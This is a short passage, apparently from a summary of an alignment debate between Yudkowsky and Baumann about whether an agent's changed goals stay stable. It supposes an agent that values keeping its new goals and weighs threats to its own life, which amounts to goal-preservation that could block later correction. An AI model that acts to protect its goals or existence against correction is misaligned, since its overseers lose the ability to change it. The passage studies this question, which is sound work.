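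Yudkowsky thought the idea failed because of this instability. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals for their own sake, though he isn't sure how to build such a preference without blocking useful changes later. A resolute agent would avoid the problem because it could treat threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to its life without coming to dislike the sphere itself.
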